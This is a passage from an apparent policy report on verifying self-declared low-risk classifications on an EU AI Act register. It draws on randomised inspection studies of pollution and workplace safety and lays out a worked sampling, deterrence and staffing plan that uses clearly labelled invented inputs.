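The plants that did not file audits may have been among the worst polluters. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at plants that had filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. They take this as evidence that especially dirty plants under the old rules tended not to file. If a similar pattern held on an AI register, the authority's checks would become more accurate but would mainly cover the providers with the least to hide.

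### When extra random inspections did little

The same researchers tested inspections by the regulator's own staff at 960 Gujarat plants. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the design in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each of the 481 plants in the treatment group got one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which plants got these extra inspections. It inspected the other 479 plants as before.

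*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that more than doubled inspections of industrial plants but raised compliance only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator assigned itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits therefore went largely to plants that it had some reason to ignore. Because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, many of these visits probably posed little threat to the plants.

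Duflo and colleagues then fitted a model of the regulator's choices to the experiment. They estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The weak effect of the extra inspections is an experimental result, but the factor of three also depends on the model. The regulator achieved this with poor information about pollution, and the model implies that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

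A pollution inspector who has visited a plant for years knows which chimney to check. An authority opening its first AI register will know much less about providers, so its early judgments about what to audit may improve on random selection by much less than the inspector's do.

### Random inspections that prevented injuries

Random safety inspections in California had a clearer effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

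Fewer reported injuries might mean that managers had learned to report less, which is a risk in any experiment that uses the regulated firm's own records. The fall in compensation costs makes this less likely, because injured workers stand to lose money if they don't report their injuries.

The three researchers later studied a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that allocated some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again about 9%. Five years is much longer than the one year covered by the Danish experiment, but the result is weak evidence about how long a tax or AI check would influence anyone, because a guard fitted to a machine keeps preventing injuries after the manager has forgotten the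 inspection.

They also used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, even though inspections may not make every dangerous workplace safer. An AI authority could apply the second approach by scoring declarations on how likely they are to be wrong. The OSHA result suggests that the authority could start doing this before it can predict how providers will respond to audits.

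### Random against discretionary inspection

Random inspections clearly helped in the United States but hardly did in India. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers compared. The California study compared inspected workplaces with ones that did not get the random inspection. In Gujarat, the regulator was already visiting the comparison plants, so the experiment measured the value of further visits. In the year before the Gujarat audit experiment began, the regulator had inspected nearly four fifths of the plants in it.

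The American inspections were also random only within a high-risk group. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, OSHA's programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Gujarat's experiment also started from highly polluting plants, but the regulator could identify many of the worst ones within that group, and the random selection didn't use that knowledge.

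The evidence favours targeting as a way to prevent harm. It gives little reason to prefer officials' personal judgment to a formula, since neither study compared the two directly. It also doesn't weaken the case for using random checks to measure an error rate. A random sample should contain fewer extreme violators than a good inspector's list, as the Gujarat sample did.

An authority can roughly estimate how much less harm it prevents when it uses random checks for measurement. Suppose it makes 300 targeted checks, and a random check prevents a third as much harm as a targeted one, as in Gujarat. Switching 100 of them to random selection reduces the harm prevented by 22%, but gives the authority its upper bound and a test of its targeting.

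These comparisons may all understate deterrence, because news of a penalty can also reach firms in the comparison group. In a non-experimental study of fines for water pollution in the United States, Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimate that a fine cut violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, and that its effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the plant that paid it. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. If AI providers talk to each other as much as plant managers seem to, one well-publicised fine could change more declarations than a few dozen unpublicised checks. But regulators did not assign the fines at random, so other changes in the same states at the same time could account for some of the fall in violations.

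### From emissions to legal categories

Paying assessors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would be risky on a register, because they would earn more by guessing what the second reader will think than by reaching their own view. Two lawyers who read the same AI assessment may disagree in good faith, whereas a second chemist who repeats a pollution reading can expect roughly the same number. The authority could limit such pay to planted declarations on which its experts already agree.

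The tax results carry over best to facts that a provider knows and an authority can verify, such as whether a tool ranks applicants. A credible threat of checks should make providers more truthful about those facts. But it doesn't help a provider judge whether a risk is "significant", and the response of high earners in Minnesota suggests that it may only encourage harder bargaining. An authority should therefore expect deterrence to reduce lies much more than doubtful interpretations. No experiment described here measures what share of wrong declarations falls into each group.

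Nobody can run such an experiment on real Article 6(3) declarations before December 2027. After that, the rarity of errors will be a bigger obstacle than it was for the Indian and Danish researchers. Suppose each provider has one declaration, 60 of the 3,000 declarations are wrong, and the authority sends a warning letter to a random half of the providers. Suppose also that the letter works extremely well and halves the number of wrong declarations in that group, leaving 15, compared with 30 in the other group. If the authority then checks 150 declarations from each group, it will find about 1.5 errors in one and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if it checked all 3,000, a gap as large as 30 to 15 would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

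Counting how many providers in each half withdraw or reclassify their systems after the letter would be easier, because it requires no checks, but the count alone wouldn't show whether the letter had made anyone more honest. A nervous provider may reclassify a harmless system, and a dishonest one may withdraw its entry and keep selling the product. The authority would have to follow up the withdrawals to learn the reasons for them, then compare those reasons between the two halves.

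## A worked verification plan for a register of 3,000 systems

An authority that opens its register in early 2028 will have no experiments on AI providers to guide it. It has to plan from assumptions, and replace them as its own results come in. The plan below uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk declarations on the register | 3,000 | Invented |
| Wrong declarations | 60 (2%) | Invented, and unknown to the authority |
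| Limit the authority wants to state | 5%, with a 5% risk of error | The authority's choice |
| Sensitivity of a check | 70% | Invented |
| Cost to a provider of classifying honestly | €300,000 | Invented |
| Fine for a deliberate misreport | €5 million | Invented, within the legal maximum for large firms |
| Declarations flagged by the risk score | 300, including 45 of the 60 wrong ones | Invented |
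| Checks the authority can make in a year | 600 | Invented |

A register of 3,000 systems is plausible. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated the saving from the Commission's proposal to abolish registration for exempt systems. It assumed that 222,750 EU companies use AI, a third of them develop it, a tenth of those developers provide high-risk systems, and a fifth of those providers could claim the exemption. That makes 1,485 providers, who would fill a register of about 3,000 if each declared two systems. The document estimated that registering takes each provider 2.5 hours, at a total cost of €148,500 a year. That cost is small given that none of the sampling below is possible without the register.

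### Choosing the limit

This authority could almost never state a limit of 1%. At a sensitivity of 70%, it would need about 407 clean checks instead of the 284 derived under "How many random checks bound the rate". If the register held 60 wrong declarations, all 407 checks would come back clean only about once in 400 attempts.

The authority could in principle state that at most 3% of declarations are wrong. If the true rate is 2%, it would have to check roughly 1,700 declarations, more than half the register, to have a 90% chance of being able to state this.

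That leaves 5%, which is three percentage points above an expected 2%. US agencies have worked to a similar tolerance. In 2018 the White House budget office asked them to estimate their improper payment rates to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, as Henderson and colleagues report, though later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

The smallest sample that could support the 5% limit is about 84 checks, all clean, up from 58 if the checks were perfect. An authority that expects to find some errors needs a larger sample.

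### The random checks and the stopping rule

The authority saves a dated copy of the register, publishes its rules, and draws 300 declarations with equal probability. Staff examine every apparent error thoroughly before counting it, so that no false alarms remain. The authority then looks at the results only twice.

1. If the 300 checks confirm four errors or fewer, it states the 5% limit and stops.
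2. If they confirm five or more, it draws another 200 declarations. It states the limit if all 500 checks together confirm ten errors or fewer.

If 151 declarations were wrong, just above the limit, each random check would have a 3.5% chance (0.7 × 151/3,000) of confirming an error. The register would have a 1.9% chance of passing at the first look and a 2.5% chance of failing there but passing at the second. The total risk of false assurance would therefore be 4.4%, within the 5% allowed.

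If the register contains 60 wrong declarations, each check has a 1.4% chance of confirming an error. The authority then has a 59% chance of being able to state the limit after 300 checks and a further 32% chance of being able to do so after 500, or about 91% in total. A single sample of 300 could allow five confirmed errors, but the authority would be unable to state the limit 25% of the time.

A confidence sequence, described under "Checking in sequence and stopping early", would let the authority review the results after every check. This has little value here because the authority must make at least 243 random checks anyway to deter deliberate misreporting. A confidence sequence would also be somewhat less precise.

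If the second look also fails, the authority has to publish the limit that its results support and cannot keep checking until the numbers improve. For example, 12 confirmed errors in 500 checks would give a limit of about 5.6%.

### The targeted checks

Of the 600 checks in the budget, the authority uses 300 for the first random draw and 100 for declarations flagged by the risk score. It holds the other 200 in reserve for a second random draw and, if that draw isn't needed, uses them for flagged declarations.

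| | Limit stated after 300 random checks | Second draw needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 300 | 500 |
| Targeted checks and follow-ups | 300 | 100 |
| Misclassified systems confirmed, on average | about 32 | about 19 |

In the first case, the random sample already includes about 30 of the 300 flagged declarations. The authority can check the remaining 270 and have 30 checks left to follow up what it finds. If it had made all 600 checks at random, it would have confirmed only about eight misclassified systems.

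The limit uses only the random checks. A weighted estimate, like the one derived under "Choosing which systems to check", could also use the targeted results and would be somewhat more precise. But the authority would have to defend its weights to providers and legislators who disliked the result, and a count of errors in an equal-chance sample is much easier to explain.

### What one confirmed error triggers

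When a check confirms an error, the authority examines the provider's other declarations and any that share its template or consultant. As before, it keeps these follow-up cases out of the sample.

Suppose the 300 random checks confirm four errors, and one of the four providers has six more declarations based on the same faulty reasoning. The random sample still contains four errors, so the authority can state its limit, and its best estimate of the error rate is 4/300 divided by 0.7, or 1.9%. If staff added the six follow-up cases, they would have ten errors in 306 checks, raise the estimate to 4.7%, and draw another 200 declarations unnecessarily.

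If one of the six later comes up in the second random draw, the authority should count it as wrong, because chance selected it. This applies even if the provider has since corrected it, because the statement is about the register on the day the authority copied it.

The plan also needs a firm rule for unanswered letters. If the authority counts a missing assessment as an error, as auditors do, five providers who ignore their letters are enough to fail the first look. Staff should follow up on every unanswered letter before anyone looks at the total number of errors.

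### Measuring against deterring

A longer register needs hardly any more checks to put an upper limit on the share of systems wrongly declared low-risk, but the number needed to deter lying grows in proportion to the register, because each provider considers only its own chance of being caught. That chance has to be about 8% here, according to the formula under "Providers who misreport on purpose".

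| Declarations on the register | Random checks to state the limit (first look) | Random checks to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 243 |
| 30,000 | 300 | about 2,430 |

Each random check serves both measurement and deterrence, so the authority needs only the larger of the two sample sizes. Measurement determines the sample size for registers of up to about 3,700 declarations, and deterrence determines it for longer ones. With 2,430 random checks on the longer register, the authority would also measure the error rate much more precisely than a 5% limit requires. If 2% of those declarations were wrong, it could typically state an upper limit of about 2.7%.

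Targeted checks do not count towards the 8%, because a provider can avoid being flagged by wording its declaration carefully. The plan gives every declaration at least a 10% chance of a random check, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. This assumes that checks detect deliberate lies as often as honest mistakes, which is probably too optimistic.

### How the plan changes with its inputs

Each row changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

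| Change | Random checks to state the 5% limit | Random checks to deter | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300, or 500 if needed | 243 | 91% chance of stating the limit |
| Register of 30,000 | 300, or 500 if needed | about 2,430 | Deterrence sets the budget |
| Register of 300 | All 300 | 25 | A full census is cheaper |
| Fine of €1 million | 300, or 500 if needed | 990 | Deterrence exceeds the budget of 600 |
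| Fine of €300,000 | 300, or 500 if needed | 2,143 | Random checks alone cannot deter at a reasonable cost |
| Sensitivity of 40% | 525, or 875 if needed | 425 | The first draw uses most of the budget |
| Sensitivity of 20% | 1,050, or 1,750 if needed | 850 | Better checks are worth more than additional ones |
| 1% of declarations wrong | 300, or 500 if needed | 243 | 94% chance of finishing at the first look |
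| 3.5% of declarations wrong | 300, or 500 if needed | 243 | About a one in three chance of stating the limit |

The two-stage plan takes an average of 382 random checks, so on a register of 300 it could call for more checks than there are declarations. A census takes 300 checks and leaves no sampling error, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from errors that the checks miss. If 16 declarations were wrong, the first number above 5%, checks with a sensitivity of 70% would confirm seven or fewer only 2.6% of the time. The authority can therefore state the 5% limit if it confirms no more than seven errors. If the true rate is 2%, there are only six errors to confirm, so the authority is certain to be able to state the limit.

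The last row is the most worrying because it could happen without any change in how providers behave. If an authority counts the 45 contested declarations from the earlier example as wrong, the rate of wrong declarations is 3.5%, and its chance of stating the 5% limit falls from 91% to about one in three. Clearer guidelines could help this authority more than several hundred extra checks.

Low fines would require the authority to check 71% of small firms' declarations every year, which would be excessive. It would do better to put the firms it catches into a stricter group.

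### Staff time and cost

Nobody has published how long it takes to check a low-risk declaration, so this plan relies on an estimate. The best available staffing figures come from Germany. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill implementing the AI Act there, gives most of the supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The government expected the agency to need 33.2 specialist posts for all its tasks under the Act. It estimated that market surveillance would take 28,480 hours a year at an average of €59.69 an hour, plus €4.1 million for IT, training and other costs.

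The Bundesregierung mostly declined to estimate hours per case because authorities had no comparable work to go by, cases varied too much, and a figure for a typical case would have been falsely precise. The totals are also uncertain. The federal economics and justice ministries' *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, an earlier draft of the same law, would have given the agency 99.7 specialist posts, three times as many as the later bill. The later bill became law on 22 July 2026, according to Germany's federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026).

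The hours per check are therefore another invented input. Suppose a first check takes either 10 or 30 hours, including letters and interviews. About 60 of the 600 declarations (the 32 real errors and about 28 false alarms) then need a thorough examination of 100 hours each. The third row instead uses the €7,000 per check assumed under "Providers who misreport on purpose", which would buy about 117 hours.

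| Assumed effort | Total hours | Full-time staff (1,600 hours a year) | Staff cost | Share of the German agency's surveillance hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours per first check | 12,000 | 7.5 | €0.7 million | 42% |
| 30 hours per first check | 24,000 | 15 | €1.4 million | 84% |
| €7,000 per check, everything included | about 70,400 | 44 | €4.2 million | 247% |

The 10-hour figure is probably too low for a sensitivity of 70%, since the document check in an earlier example caught only 60% of errors. The Commission's plans for its AI Office suggest an upper limit. It wanted 50 enforcement staff to supervise at least 230 AI systems, up to 100 more inside large platforms, and "hundreds" of smaller ones. If there are 300 smaller ones, that is about 160 hours per system per year. This time covers supervision of everything the Act requires, so checking one classification should take much less.

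Even at the middle estimate, the plan would take most of the German agency's surveillance time, which also has to cover high-risk systems. One national authority could hardly carry it out alone, but the register is European, so the member states can share the work. If the 27 states each wanted their own limit, they would need about 8,100 checks at the first look alone, more than twice the number of declarations on the register. A joint sample needs 300 checks at that stage, or about 11 per country. At 30 hours per first check, the whole joint plan of 600 checks would take the average member state about 890 hours a year, roughly half of one person's time.

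### What the authority can publish

Suppose the first 300 checks confirm three errors. The authority could then honestly publish this sentence:

> We conclude that no more than 150 (5%) of the 3,000 systems registered as exempt on 1 March 2028 were misclassified, provided that our checks detect at least 70% of misclassified systems. We used a method that gives false assurance at most 5% of the time.

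The proviso about sensitivity matters most. If the checks recognise only 40% of wrong declarations, the same results support a limit no tighter than 8.8%, or about 263 systems. The authority can test its staff with planted cases. If they recognise 34 out of 40, the lower limit on their sensitivity is just above 70%, with a 2.5% risk of error. The authority could then keep the combined risk below 5% by allowing only three errors at the first look and nine at the second, but this would lower its chance of success from 91% to about 84%. The proviso should still stay in the sentence, because planted cases are a poor test of how well staff recognise documents that a provider has written to deceive.

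The phrase "registered as exempt" also limits the sentence, which does not cover providers who decided that Annex III did not apply to them. Some open-source systems may be missing from the register as well. Article 2(12) of the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, excludes free and open-source systems unless their providers market them as high-risk or they fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. A provider that considers its open-source system exempt could therefore argue that it has nothing to register.

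Alongside the sentence, the authority should publish its stopping rule, the version of the guidelines its staff applied, how many declarations were contested and how it counted them, and how many providers never replied.

The authority may also want to give a best estimate, here 3/300 divided by 0.7, or about 43 wrong declarations among the 3,000 systems. It should warn that estimates from samples that stop at 300 tend to be too low, because it stops there only when it has found few errors. If the true number is 60, these estimates average about 40, while those from samples that continue to 500 average about 77. The 5% limit already allows for this, because its calculation includes both looks, at 300 and at 500.

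The authority can use the targeted checks to make a second statement. If it has confirmed and corrected 32 misclassified systems in total, it can subtract them from the limit and say, under the same proviso, that no more than 118 systems on the March register are still misclassified. It can subtract only errors that were already there on 1 March, and it must leave out any system whose provider has withdrawn the entry but still sells the product.
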